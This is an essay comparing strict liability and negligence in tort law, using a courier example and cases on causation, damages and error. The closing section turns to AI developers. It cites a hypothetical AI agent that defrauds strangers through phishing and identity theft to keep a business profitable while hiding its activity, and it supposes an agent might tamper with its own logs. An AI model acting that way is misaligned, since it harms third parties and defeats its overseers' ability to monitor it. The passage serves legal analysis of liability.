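| Cost of care | Strict liability, all harm traced | Strict liability, half traced | Strict liability, half traced, damages doubled | Negligence, half traced |
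|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 70 | 45 | 70 | 45 |
| 35 | 65 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| 60 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 60 |

The standard remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the fraction of the harm the injurer would otherwise pay for. Here the court charges 2,000 for a bicycle worth 1,000, which returns the courier's expected costs to their original values, so he spends 35 again. Shavell regards this as the best general justification for punitive damages, meaning damages greater than the harm. The justification applies to a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not to one that does its damage in plain view.

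The court now has to know q, which it cannot learn from the case in front of it, because q depends on how many other cases were never traced. If the court believes that neighbours trace half of all crushed bicycles when they trace only a quarter, its doubled award leaves the courier expecting to pay 500 per bicycle, and he goes back to spending 20. The rate also differs between injurers, because some hide what they do, and a larger award gives them more reason to hide it.

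Negligence works better than strict liability when under-detection is moderate, as the last column shows. The courier escapes liability by spending 35, and this is still his cheapest choice when half the harm goes untraced. In this example, he abandons due care only if the neighbour traces less than 35% of the damage. A court applying negligence therefore does not need to know where q lies within a wide range, while a court applying strict liability needs a reasonable estimate of it.

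Medical injuries show how hard the estimate can be. In *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, Localio and colleagues (1991) matched the records of about 30,000 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984 with malpractice claims in the state. Physicians reviewing the records judged that negligent treatment had injured 280 of these patients, and eight of the 280 had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers estimated that about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence filed claims, which would imply multiplying damages by about 65.

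They also estimated that negligent injuries in the state outnumbered malpractice claims by 7.6 to 1. A court that used this ratio would multiply damages by 7.6 instead. The ratio overstates the chance that a negligent injury leads to a claim, because most claims came from patients in whom the reviewers found no negligent injury. Even the lower rate might not hold under strict liability, where a patient needs to suspect only that the treatment harmed him, not that somebody was careless.

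Victims may also know who harmed them but not sue, because suing would cost more than they would recover. In Shavell's example, a precaution costing 1 would reduce the chance of a loss of 100 from certainty to 1%. If a lawsuit would cost the victim 200, he will not sue. The injurer knows this and does not take the precaution, so the loss of 100 always occurs. The threat of a suit would have reduced the total expected cost to 4, including the occasional cost of litigation.

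The problem is worst when an injurer spreads the harm thinly. A factory whose fumes do 5 of damage to each of 10,000 households does 50,000 of harm, but no household will go to court for 5. A class action, in which one suit covers all the households, can solve this. The court then has to establish who breathed the fumes and the average damage, usually from statistics, because examining each household would cost more than the harm.

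### Whose harm it was

Saying that the courier caused the damage means that the bicycle would have been intact if he had stayed out of the lane. Like the finding of breach, this compares what happened with something that did not happen. The comparison is often easy, and strict liability makes it easier in one respect, because the court can ask what would have happened without the van. Under negligence, the court may also have to ask what would have happened if the courier had driven the same van through with its mirrors folded. Shavell notes that courts often lack the information to answer this second question.

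Suppose, though, that other vehicles use the lane, that together they have a 12% chance of crushing the bicycle in a year, and that the damage looks the same whoever did it. If the courier takes no care, he adds another 10 percentage points. When the neighbour finds a crushed bicycle, the probability that the courier did it is 10/22, or about 45%. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if he more probably than not caused the harm. The courier therefore never pays, and strict liability gives him no reason to take care.

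Some courts have made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they were responsible. Suppose the courier spends 35 on care, which reduces his own risk to 3%. The chance of a crushed bicycle is then 15%, and the probability that he crushed it is 3/15, so he pays a fifth of the loss, or 200, whenever a bicycle is crushed. His expected payment is 15% of 200, or 30, which equals the harm he can expect to cause. His expected payment also equals his expected harm at every other level of care, so he chooses to spend 35, as he should.

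This restores his incentives but undoes much of the informational advantage. As Shavell notes, the court must know p(x) to calculate the proportion. To arrive at 3/15, it has to know that a driver who takes this much care has a 3% chance of an accident, and that the courier took this much care. Strict liability was supposed to let the court ignore both facts. The court can still ignore what care costs and what more care would have achieved.

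Causation is even harder to establish when harm appears long after exposure. Suppose a town would have had ten cancer cases over several decades, but a chemical leaking from a plant raises the number to fourteen. For any one patient, the probability that the chemical caused the cancer is 4/14, or 29%. Under the more-probable-than-not rule, all fourteen patients lose, although the plant caused four of the cancers. Under proportional liability, each patient recovers 29% of his loss, so the plant pays for the equivalent of four cancers. But the court has to know that there would have been ten cases without the leak, and must work out from old records who was living in the town at the time and how much of the chemical reached them.

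In other cases the product is clearly the cause but nobody knows who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered the claims of women who had developed cancer after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. The women could not identify which firm had made the drug their mothers took, because so many firms had sold it so long before. The court allowed them to recover from manufacturers in proportion to each firm's share of the market. Market share is much easier to find than p(x), and it was a sensible substitute because the firms had made the drug to a common formula. Shavell points out that when one firm's version is safer than another's, basing liability on market share treats both as equally dangerous, which reduces the reward for making a safer product.

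Mistakes about causation also do more damage under strict liability. A firm that must pay for cancers it did not cause may take excessive precautions or close a plant that is worth running. In the basic model of negligence, the same mistake does no harm, because a careful firm pays nothing either way and a careless one has one more reason to become careful. If courts can also err about breach, however, firms take too much care, and holding them responsible for cancers they did not cause makes this worse.

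### What the victim should have done

Suppose the neighbour can now protect his bicycle by leaning it against the wall instead of leaving it on its stand. This costs him 5 a year in inconvenience and reduces the chance of an accident by one percentage point, whatever the driver does. He ought to do it, because it removes 10 of expected harm. If the driver still spends 35, total cost falls from 65 to 60.

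Under pure strict liability, the neighbour will not spend 5 to lean his bicycle against the wall, because the driver will compensate him in full for any damage. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim who took less than due care. The neighbour then moves his bicycle to keep his claim, and the driver still spends 35 on care because he expects to pay for any remaining accidents.

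To apply the defence, the court has to find out how much of a burden leaning the bicycle is for the neighbour, how much it reduces the risk when the driver is behaving properly, and where the bicycle was standing on the day. The court therefore has to make the Hand comparison after all, for the victim's precautions instead of the injurer's. If it hears about the neighbour's choice only after the bicycle has been crushed, it can judge him with the same hindsight it would apply to a driver.

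Shavell concedes that strict liability has a smaller informational advantage in such cases, but his own analysis implies that it is much smaller. In the two-sided model, he writes, a court must be able to calculate optimal care for at least one party under any of the rules he considers. Under plain negligence, the court sets a standard only for the driver, because the neighbour expects to bear the loss and so takes care anyway. Under strict liability with the defence, it sets a standard only for the neighbour. Strict liability still has an advantage if the victim's precautions are simpler or easier to see than the injurer's, as they probably are when the victim is a bicycle owner and the injurer is a chemical plant. When two drivers collide at a junction, it is hard to see what the advantage would be.

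The defence can also put the burden of care on the wrong person. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine an accident costing $100 that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If the victim loses all compensation whenever he could have prevented the accident for less than it cost, the injurer can save his $5 and rely on the victim to spend $50. They describe this as a flaw in negligence with the defence, but an injurer under strict liability could reason the same way. A better defence would apply only where the victim's precaution was cheaper, so the court would have to know the cost of both.

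### Finding the better judge

Calabresi and Hirschoff use the term "reverse Hand test" for a rule that makes the injurer pay unless the victim failed to take a worthwhile precaution. A court applying it must weigh the same costs as under the original Hand test, and the main difference is who bears the cost of accidents that were not worth preventing. Under their own test, the court instead decides which party was better placed to weigh those costs and act on the result, and that party bears the loss.

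Their examples show what a court would look for. Suppose a product causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A clear warning does little to help the user, because he can't know whether he is the one who will be hurt. The manufacturer can compare the cost of the lost legs with the cost of research into a safer product, or into a test that would identify the vulnerable users. The loss should therefore fall on the manufacturer.

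If such a test exists, and the product is a cosmetic with plenty of substitutes, a user who tests positive is better placed than the manufacturer to decide whether to keep using it. If the product is the only drug that can save his life, he knows the risk but has no real choice, and the manufacturer is again the better decision-maker. The court thus has to look at what each party knew and what alternatives each had, but it doesn't have to put a price on a leg to decide who is liable.

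The adjudicator does not have to decide whether anyone behaved well. A man may have an excellent reason for driving his lawnmower along the road, but he bears the loss because he is better placed than the manufacturer to judge the risk. A worker may use a machine carelessly, but if his employer knows that workers sometimes do, and could buy a machine that is harder to misuse, the employer bears the loss.

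Calabresi and Hirschoff concede that the judgment is not simple, but believe that courts would usually find it easier than applying the Hand formula or its reverse, because they would compare the parties' knowledge and options instead of measuring costs. That seems right for the lane, where a court could plausibly say, without learning any of the numbers in the table, that the driver is the better judge of the risk because he decides on every trip how fast to go and how close to pass. The court would not have to set a standard for either party, but the neighbour would recover in full wherever he left his bicycle, and the total cost would be 65 a year instead of 60.

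The answer is less clear when one party is the better judge and the other is better able to act. Calabresi and Hirschoff say that the court must then compare their advantages. Whether the driver's greater control outweighs the neighbour's greater knowledge depends on what each could have achieved and at what cost, so in hard cases the court has to do something close to the calculation that the test was meant to avoid.

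### Which harms count

No court holds people liable for every harm that would not have happened without them. If the courier's van makes a cyclist stop, and a falling branch then hits the cyclist, the van was literally a cause of the injury. Lawyers handle such cases using the doctrine of proximate cause, which limits liability to consequences suitably connected to the risk.

Strict liability also needs limits of this kind. *Why Negligence Dominates Tort* (Henderson, 2002) describes a Washington case in which distant blasting frightened mink on a fur farm into killing their young. The blaster did not have to pay, even though American courts hold firms that use explosives strictly liable. The court asked whether this was one of the dangers that made blasting exceptionally hazardous. Calabresi and Hirschoff give similar examples, such as a tiger that chews up a lawn and a bomb that rolls onto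 somebody's foot without exploding.

Some ways of drawing the line reintroduce the judgment that strict liability was meant to avoid. If the court asks whether a sensible blaster would have foreseen the harm and guarded against it, the answer depends on the three quantities in the Hand formula: how likely the harm was, how serious it would be and what guarding against it would have cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff complained in 1972 that courts looking for the limits of strict liability often either argued over words or weighed the costs of accidents against the costs of avoiding them.

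Product liability is the clearest example. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, so the court has to decide what counts as a defect. If a single bottle explodes because of a manufacturing flaw, the court can compare it with the other bottles. When the complaint is about the design, every unit is the same, and the court needs another standard. Rothstein and Coleman's *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence* discusses the many courts that weigh the product's risks against its benefits. Henderson argues that liability for designs and warnings is actually negligence, since in design cases the plaintiff generally has to show that the manufacturer could have made the product safer at an acceptable cost.

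Henderson argues mainly against strict enterprise liability, the proposal that businesses in general should pay for the accidents they cause whether or not they were careful. He imagines a man working at a wood lathe in his basement after a lunch of pasta and two beers. The light goes out, he steps on a roller skate, and his hand goes into the machine. He sues the builder, the electrical subcontractor, and the makers and sellers of the pasta, the beer, the skate and the lathe. Henderson stipulates that each defendant's product or work was necessary for the accident to happen. Under existing law, a court can dismiss nearly all the defendants at once because they did nothing wrong and sold nothing defective. Under strict enterprise liability, Henderson argues, a court could not rely on fault or defect and would have no rational way to decide which of them should pay, or how much.

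On this view, the finding of breach adds a task for courts under negligence, but it also narrows the many causes of a loss to the few that matter. Under strict liability, courts need some other finding to narrow them. Dividing the loss among all the defendants would not solve the problem, because Shavell shows that when several injurers act independently, each has too little reason to be careful unless he faces the whole loss. A well-functioning negligence rule avoids this, because each party knows that if he alone is careless, he will pay for the whole loss.

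Gregory Keating, a law professor who defends enterprise liability, gives the best reply. His *Products Liability as Enterprise Liability* denies that enterprise liability is inherently limitless, because an enterprise answers only for the characteristic risks of its activity. Identifying those risks is as central to enterprise liability as finding fault is to negligence. *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?* (Keating 2024) applies this to products. Skis are meant for sliding downhill at speeds that can injure the skier, so those injuries belong to the skier's activity and not the manufacturer's. Injuries from trimming a hedge with a lawnmower likewise belong to the user's activity. An exploding bottle is different, because ordinary bottles do not explode, users cannot influence whether a new one is flawed, and the quality of the manufacturing process determines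 how many are. The court can therefore attribute the accident to the manufacturer without criticising anything the manufacturer did.

Henderson accepts strict liability for manufacturing defects and for blasting, because lawmakers or courts have defined those areas in advance, but he objects to using "characteristic risk" as a general test. Keating concedes much of this. He grants that design and warning cases are much harder, because people design products with users in mind and use them in ways that reflect the design. He also accepts that enterprise liability works only where courts can reliably attribute risks to activities, and becomes erratic or worse where they cannot. He describes liability for design defects under the older American rules as "strict in application and fault-based in prescription", since a court that condemns a design is in effect telling the manufacturer to change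 it.

Keating argues more convincingly that strict liability need not be boundless, and Henderson that the boundary is hard to find. In the basement, it is not obvious whether drowsiness after two beers is a characteristic risk of brewing or of operating a lathe after lunch. If the court must settle that before it can apply strict liability, its task may be as difficult as deciding whether anybody was careless.

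### Paying without finding fault

Some compensation schemes avoid many of these questions by doing without lawsuits. The oldest widespread example is workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were careless. Henderson considers it workable because the statutes specify which employers they cover, and because the injury must arise out of and in the course of the job. Officials can decide whether most accidents meet this requirement from their time and place. Calabresi and Hirschoff note that even this requirement has produced disputes.

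New Zealand went much further in 1974. A public body, now called the Accident Compensation Corporation, pays for nearly every kind of accidental injury, and in exchange the injured lose the right to sue for compensatory damages. It covers treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings, and pays for permanent impairment according to a scale, so nobody has to persuade a jury what the pain was worth. Nobody has to identify the injurer either, so a person who falls off a ladder at home has the same right to payment as someone hit by a van.

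The scheme is cheap to run. Bismark and Paterson (2006), in *No-Fault Compensation in New Zealand*, report that administration took about 10% of its spending, compared with 50% to 60% in other countries' malpractice systems. Citing several American estimates, Shavell puts the administrative cost of the whole liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. These figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is too large for accounting differences to explain all of it.

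Removing the finding of fault accounts for only part of the saving. New Zealand also stopped identifying injurers, and it replaced individual awards for pain with a scale and opposing lawyers with a claims office. A strict-liability court would still have to do much of what the scheme has dropped. The scheme also gives up the incentive that strict liability was supposed to provide, because it is funded by levies and taxes, and a doctor who injures a patient does not pay more into it as a result.

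Causation has proved the hardest finding to get rid of. Until 2005, an injured patient in New Zealand had to show either that someone had made a medical error or that the outcome was both rare and severe. Parliament then removed the question of error, but the patient must still show that the treatment caused the injury and that the injury was not an ordinary consequence of the treatment, which can be hard to tell if the patient was already ill. The scheme also excludes most disease, so officials still have to determine whether an accident or an illness caused a disability. Someone who can no longer walk after a fall receives up to 80% of his earnings, while someone who can no longer walk because of an illness generally has to rely on ordinary welfare benefits.

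## When the court gets the standard or the damages wrong

A court applying strict liability has fewer facts to find than one applying negligence, but it depends more on measuring the harm correctly. It influences the courier only through the damages he must pay, so if it misjudges the harm, he takes the wrong amount of care. Under negligence, the court influences him mainly through the level of care it requires, and it can misjudge the harm quite badly without changing what he does. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether courts are more accurate at measuring harm or at setting the level of care, as well as on how many findings each rule requires.

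### Errors in one direction

Suppose courts regularly award 500 for a bicycle worth 1,000 because they ignore any loss the owner cannot prove. The courier then spends only 20 on care under strict liability but still spends 35 under negligence, just as if the neighbour traced half as many accidents.

If courts award 3,000 instead, then under strict liability getting out of the van to check the gap costs him 25 and saves him 30 in expected damages, so he checks and spends 60 in total. Under negligence he again spends 35, because he does not expect to pay damages.

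Negligence still works despite these errors because the courier's expected costs drop sharply at the standard, from about 65 if he falls just short of it to 35 if he just meets it. Wrong damages change the size of the drop, but he still has reason to meet the standard until damages fall below 350, when taking no care and paying for the accidents becomes cheaper than spending 35.

The lane example makes strict liability look less sensitive to errors in damages than it is. Because the courier has only four levels of care to choose from, he spends 35 under strict liability for any award between 750 and 2,500. If he could adjust his care by tiny amounts, as in the standard model, any consistent error in damages would change it slightly. Negligence's tolerance for such errors does not depend on his having so few options, since Shavell derives it in the continuous model. In their textbook *Law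 & Economics*, Cooter and Ulen point out that under negligence an injurer also takes the same care if he moderately misjudges what a court would award, or if courts make moderate errors about who caused an accident.

Errors in the standard, by contrast, change the courier's behavior under negligence but not under strict liability. If the court mistakenly sets due care at 60, he gets out of the van on every trip, because meeting the standard costs him 60, while spending 35 and remaining liable would cost him an expected 65. If the court sets due care at 20, he spends 20 and leaves his mirrors out. Under strict liability, the court sets no standard for him, so it can't make either mistake.

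| Court's mistake | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 35 |
| Damages of 500 | 20 | 35 |
| Damages of 3,000 | 60 | 35 |
| Due care of 20 | 35 | 20 |
| Due care of 60 | 35 | 60 |

The total cost to society is 65 when the courier spends the right amount on care, 70 when he spends 20, and 80 when he spends 60. In this example, too much care wastes more than too little.

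Shavell notes that injurers will obey an excessive standard only if that costs them less than being negligent and paying for the accidents. If the court demanded precautions costing 70, the courier would instead spend 35 on precautions and pay 30 for all the accidents that followed, for a total of 65. The court would in effect have imposed strict liability unintentionally.

Courts may also correct a bad standard over time. Cooter and Ulen compare a court that applies the Hand formula in case after case to a climber who reaches a summit in fog by always going uphill. This seems right for a standard that is too low. If courts have been demanding only 20, the next plaintiff can point to the unfolded mirrors. An excessive standard is harder to correct, because couriers who spend 60 are never in breach, and a courier can challenge the standard only by violating it and risking liability.

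### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) defines a price as what someone pays for doing a permitted thing and a sanction as a penalty for doing a forbidden one. Strict liability works like a price and negligence like a sanction. People respond to the size of a price, but with a sanction they respond mainly to where the law draws the line between permitted and forbidden. Cooter therefore recommends that officials set a price when they can measure the harm in each case but do not know how people ought to behave, and impose a sanction when they know how people ought to behave but cannot measure the harm.

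A 1985 summary in the magazine *Regulation* restates Cooter's advice in terms of the cost of accurate information. A sanction is better if information about the right behaviour costs less to get than information about the harm, and a price is better if it costs more. Cooter and Ulen turn this into a rule of thumb that courts should use strict liability in a class of cases if they assess damages more accurately than standards, and negligence if the reverse is true.

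Strict liability does better on this test when a driver crushes a bicycle, because a bicycle has a market price, while the right amount of care when driving down a lane depends on probabilities that few judges know. Negligence does better when the danger comes from driving past a school. Courts have no agreed way to value a child's life, but a highway authority can work out a reasonable speed for the street, and a court that adopts it may get the standard roughly right even if its damages are far too low.

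There is little evidence of how accurate courts are, which makes it hard to apply the rule of thumb more widely. Cooter and Ulen argue that American courts consistently err in setting the standard of care under the Hand formula, because they overlook the risk that injurers run themselves. If a robber injures a customer in an unguarded bank, the court should weigh the cost of a guard against the safety of both the customers and the bank's money. A court that leaves out the money requires too little care. Jury awards for similar injuries vary widely, but that does not show that they are too high or too low on average.

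### Errors nobody can predict

Random variation in damages does little harm if the average award is right. If half of all courts would award 500 for the bicycle and half 1,500, the courier still expects to pay 1,000 per accident, so under strict liability he still spends 35 on care. This assumes that only his average cost matters to him. On that assumption, Cooter and Ulen conclude that random errors in damages leave care unchanged under every liability rule. Erratic awards are therefore a weaker objection to strict liability than awards that are regularly too high or too low.

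Random errors in the standard do change behaviour, even when they average out. Lecture notes for ECON 522 at the University of Wisconsin illustrate this with a construction company whose workers would each suffer $100,000 of harm from an injury. Without safety equipment, the risk of an injury is 2%. Low-quality equipment costs $200 and reduces the risk to 1.2%, and high-quality equipment costs $400 and reduces it to 1.1%. Low-quality equipment is the best choice because its total cost, including expected harm, is $1,400, compared with $1,500 for high-quality equipment and $2,000 for none.

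The company does not know whether a court will require low-quality equipment (a 50% chance), high-quality equipment (25%) or none (25%). The average requirement costs $200, which is the right amount. But a company that buys low-quality equipment expects to pay $500, which is $200 for the equipment plus a quarter of the $1,200 of expected harm. High-quality equipment costs $400 and removes all risk of liability, so the company buys that.

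Uncertainty can also lead to too little care. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when each result occurs. Their x measures how risky the injurer's behaviour is, so a higher x means less care, the reverse of x in the lane example. More risk brings the injurer a benefit B(x), such as time saved, and imposes expected harm L(x) on others. The best level of risk, x*, maximises B(x) − L(x). At that level B′(x*) = L′(x*), where the prime marks a rate of change, so the benefit of slightly more risk equals the additional expected harm.

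The court sets a maximum permitted risk, z, and makes an injurer who exceeds it pay for all the harm. The injurer has to act before he knows z. F(x) is the probability that z will turn out to be below x, which is also the probability that the court will hold him liable if he chooses x and causes harm. He therefore expects to gain

B(x) − F(x)L(x).

To find out whether he will stay at x*, Calfee and Craswell calculate how this gain changes if he takes slightly more risk. Since B′(x*) equals L′(x*), the answer is

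[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

He gains by taking too little care if this is positive, and by taking too much if it is negative.

The part before the minus sign is the additional harm he does not expect to pay for, because a lenient court may let him off. The part after it is the cost to him of making liability more likely. Riskier behaviour gives the court more reason to find him liable, and if it does, he pays for all the harm, including any that would have happened even if he had behaved perfectly.

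The lane example can produce either result. Suppose half the judges would demand care of 20 and half would demand 60. If the courier spends 20 on care, he expects to pay 45 in total, including half of the 50 of expected harm. If he spends another 15 to fold in the mirrors, he prevents 20 of harm but satisfies no more judges, so his expected damages fall by only 10 and his expected total rises to 50. He therefore spends 20, although the judges demand 40 on average.

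Suppose the judges disagree by smaller amounts, so that a courier who spends 35 has a 40% chance of liability if he has an accident. Sounding his horn whenever he enters the lane would cost him 4 a year and cut the risk of an accident from 3% to 2.7%. That prevents only 3 of expected harm, so it is not worth the cost. But if it also impresses the judges enough to halve his chance of liability, to 20%, his expected damages fall from 12 to 5.4. He saves 6.6, so he sounds the horn. Only 1.2 of that saving comes from preventing harm, and the other 5.4 comes from his lower chance of being held liable.

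Calfee and Craswell find that too much care is more likely when substantial harm remains even at the optimal level of care, x*, because the injurer then gains more by escaping liability. Schwartz, reviewing this work, concludes that injurers will generally take too much care unless decision-makers' views differ greatly. Shavell reaches a similar conclusion about courts that know the right standard but misjudge what the injurer did, and about drivers who cannot fully control their care from moment to moment. For example, a driver who might sneeze and swerve has reason to leave a larger margin than he otherwise should.

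An unpredictable standard also weakens the claim that errors in damages do not matter under negligence. With judges split between 20 and 60, the courier spends 20 if they award 1,000 for a bicycle, but 60 if they award 3,000. At the higher award, spending 20 would cost him 95 and spending 35 would cost him 80. Under negligence, an injurer can ignore the size of the award only if he knows how much care will protect him from liability.

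### Correcting for an unpredictable standard

A vague standard usually leads injurers to take too much care, so Cooter and Ulen advise courts to apply it leniently. Calfee and Craswell show that lower damages can also correct the problem. In the horn example, the courier stops sounding the horn if the court awards 600 instead of 1,000, because sounding it then saves him just under 4. Multiplying damages, the usual remedy when injurers sometimes escape liability, would make matters worse. A 40% chance of liability implies a multiplier of 2.5, and the horn would then save him 16.5.

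To make these corrections, a court must know how other courts are likely to rule and how much their rulings would change if the injurer took slightly more care. This is difficult for a judge who is already unsure of the right standard. Calfee and Craswell acknowledge that the corrections would be hard to administer.

Another solution is to charge a careless injurer only for harm that due care would have prevented. Schwartz credits this argument to Kahan and Grady. Kahan's example is a fence that protects passers-by from cricket balls. Suppose the best height is ten feet but courts demand eleven. If the owner builds a ten-foot fence, he should pay only for balls that clear it but would have hit an eleven-foot fence. The extra foot costs more than the harm it prevents, so he still builds the fence at ten feet, despite the court's mistake, and pays for those balls.

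If a court wrongly required the courier in the lane to spend 60 on care and he spent 35, it would charge him only for the accidents he could have avoided by getting out of the van to check the gap. These make up a third of his accidents and cost him an expected 10 a year, so he would not spend another 25 to avoid them. But while a court can see how high a cricket ball flew, a crushed bicycle looks the same whether or not checking the gap would have saved it. The court would have to charge a third of the loss each time, and to work out that fraction it must know how the chance of an accident changes with care. Schwartz suspects that courts limit damages in this way when they can easily tell whether more care would have prevented the accident, and charge for all the harm when they can't.

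This solution does not help with standards that are too low or that courts enforce only sometimes. If injurers pay only for preventable harm, the part of Calfee and Craswell's expression after the minus sign disappears, and uncertainty can lead only to too little care.

Schwartz also describes models in which people choose whether to obey the law, and in these models punishing the careful and excusing the careless both reduce compliance. Suppose the courier can spend either 35 or nothing on care, and careless drivers escape liability for 60% of their accidents. Carelessness then costs him 40 on average, so he still prefers to spend 35. But if courts also hold careful drivers liable for 20% of their accidents, being careful costs him 41 on average, so he spends nothing.

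### When the courier cannot pay

So far the courier has been able to pay whatever the court awards. If he instead owns only 450, and his care consists of time and effort that don't use up his savings, then under strict liability the total of his care and expected damages is 45 with no care, 42.5 with care valued at 20, and 48.5 with care valued at 35. He therefore chooses 20. Under negligence he chooses 35, because that removes his liability and gives him a lower total than either alternative. The figures are the same as if the court had set damages at 450, but here the court cannot change his choice by awarding more.

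Negligence loses this advantage if the court sets the standard too high. If the court requires the courier to spend 60 on care, one with assets of 450 will not comply, because he can spend 20 instead and expect to pay 42.5 in total, including damages. A solvent courier would have obeyed the same mistaken standard. Low assets therefore not only weaken strict liability but also make negligence more sensitive to errors in the standard.

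Limited assets also reduce the effect of strict liability on how often people take risks. Using the lane instead of the main road was worth 50 a year to the courier, but strict liability kept him out because driving there would have cost him 65. If he has only 450 to lose, driving there costs him 42.5, so he goes back to using the lane and takes less care there than he would under negligence.

He is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. If he spends 35 on care, a fair premium for full cover would be 30, while without insurance he would expect to lose only 13.5. Shavell considers compulsory insurance, which restores the right incentives if insurers can observe care and charge less to those who take more. But the insurer then has to find out how the courier drives, which strict liability was supposed to spare the court from doing. Another remedy is to make his employer pay for the accidents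 he causes, if the employer has money and some control over his driving.

### Expensive cases and frequent cases

Strict liability brings more claims, but each disputed claim costs more under negligence, so either rule can be more expensive overall. Suppose 100 couriers each spend 35 on care and together crush three bicycles a year. A claim costs both sides and the court 200 in total under strict liability, and 500 under negligence because somebody has to establish how the courier drove. If all three owners claim under strict liability, the cost is 600 a year. Negligence is cheaper only if fewer than two in five owners sue.

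The number of negligence suits depends largely on how often courts err. Shavell notes that if courts never made mistakes, the state could offer to pay for every negligence suit and spend nothing, because injurers would take due care and nobody would sue. But if courts find careful couriers liable 40% of the time, a claim for 1,000 is worth 400 on average. An owner who has to spend 300 to sue will do so, and the three suits will cost a total of 1,500 a year. Errors about breach therefore encourage more suits as well as distorting care.

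Schwartz notes that the prospect of avoiding a suit can also make injurers too careful. Sounding the horn reduces the courier's chance of liability from 40% to 20%. This lowers the value of the neighbour's claim from 400 to 200, so he no longer spends 300 to pursue it. The horn now saves the courier all 12 of his expected damages, plus whatever he would have paid his lawyer.

Even a large number of suits is worthwhile if the threat of being sued prevents more harm than the suits and the extra care cost together. In the lane, strict liability lowers the total cost of care and accidents from 100 to 65 per courier, while the claims cost 6. Even if every owner sued under negligence, the suits would cost 15 per courier, still well below the saving of 35. Shavell is less confident about car accidents, which account for about half of American tort litigation. Drivers are careful mainly because they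 fear injury or prosecution, so much of the money spent on those suits may achieve little.

### Facts that outsiders can use

In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), Jacob and Shapira argued that some of the cost of negligence suits pays for useful information. To decide whether a defendant was careless, the parties must find out what he knew, what he could have done and how his conduct compared with other people's. Customers, employers and regulators can use those facts to decide whether to deal with him. A strict-liability suit usually reveals only that he caused harm. Jacob and Shapira therefore treat the information negligence requires as partly a public good, meaning that people who did not pay for it can benefit from it.

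They argue that bad news damages a reputation only if people hear it, believe it and take it as evidence about the future. As an example, they cite a study of plane crashes by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney. Airlines' share prices fell when the *Wall Street Journal* blamed a crash on something internal, such as poor maintenance, but not when it blamed the weather or an airport's ground crew. A crash gives passengers reason to avoid an airline only if the airline was at fault.

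The theory may also explain why some physicians' organisations favoured strict liability for medical injuries in the 1990s, although it would have made physicians easier to sue. Jacob and Shapira point out that insurance generally covers the damages but cannot restore a surgeon's reputation. The organisations' position is some evidence that the public uses the information, but not strong evidence, because a surgeon may hate being called careless even if no patient reads the verdict. Better evidence comes from databases of physicians' records, some open to the public and others only to institutions such as hospitals and licensing boards.

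Jacob and Shapira concede that strict liability also produces some information. A driver whom courts have held liable for ten accidents is probably worse than one with none, though this becomes known only after the ten accidents. Plaintiffs seeking punitive damages investigate what the defendant knew under either rule. But accident counts can mislead. If patients judged surgeons by them, good surgeons would have a reason to refuse the most difficult cases.

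The theory works best when the potential victims are also customers, as patients are. Shavell's model of product risks supports it in that case, because firms in the model take optimal care even without liability if buyers can see how risky each firm's product is. But the basic accident model concerns harm to strangers, and the courier's customers may not care about damage to his neighbour's bicycle. Jacob and Shapira themselves report that share prices react strongly when companies mistreat customers or investors, but only mildly when they harm third parties.

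Outsiders also need access to the facts. Depositions from lawsuits over cribs and car seats helped the *Chicago Tribune* expose dangerous baby products, even though the cases settled. In other cases, a judge seals the documents or the parties agree to keep them secret. Defendants have the most reason to pay for secrecy when the facts are most damaging, so Jacob and Shapira want judges to consider the public's interest before allowing secrecy.

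More seriously, the information can be wrong. If a court decides with hindsight that a competent surgeon was careless, patients will avoid someone they should have trusted. The lost business also adds to damages that may already equal the harm, and it need not be proportional to that harm. If a finding of negligence cost the courier another 1,000 in lost customers, sounding his horn would save him 13.2 a year but prevent only 3 of harm.

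## What courts would have to establish about AI developers

American courts have only begun to decide who pays when an AI system harms someone. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that, under existing law, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Most legal scholars who have written about AI would replace negligence or add a stricter rule to it. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some changes, and much of the disagreement is about what a court can find out.

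In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) uses an example to argue for strict liability. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals the identities of those who reply. It hides its activity, so a reasonably careful user would not have prevented or noticed the fraud. A victim sues the model's developer.

### One claim under both rules

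| What the victim must prove | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| A loss, and its size | Yes | Yes |
| That the developer's model caused it | Yes | Yes |
| That the law protects strangers against this kind of loss | Yes, as a duty of care | Yes, as an activity and a harm that the strict rule covers |
| That the developer took too little care | Yes | No |
| That enough care would have prevented the loss | Yes | No |

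The loss and its source are fairly easy to prove here, because the victim has bank statements and the agent normally leaves a log of its instructions, the tools it used and the results. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes such logs as the main evidence in disputes about agents. An agent trying to hide its actions might tamper with the log, unless someone keeps a copy it can't access.

A court could dismiss the negligence claim for lack of a duty before it examines the developer's conduct. Ramakrishnan discusses an almost identical case, in which an agent defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. American negligence law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. In the classic New York case, accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, a lender relied on it and lost money, and the court denied recovery. The phishing victim could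 therefore prove that the developer was grossly careless and still lose. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be serious wrongs, such as fraud, if a person did them. He finds some support in a 2023 New York decision, which allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known that he might.

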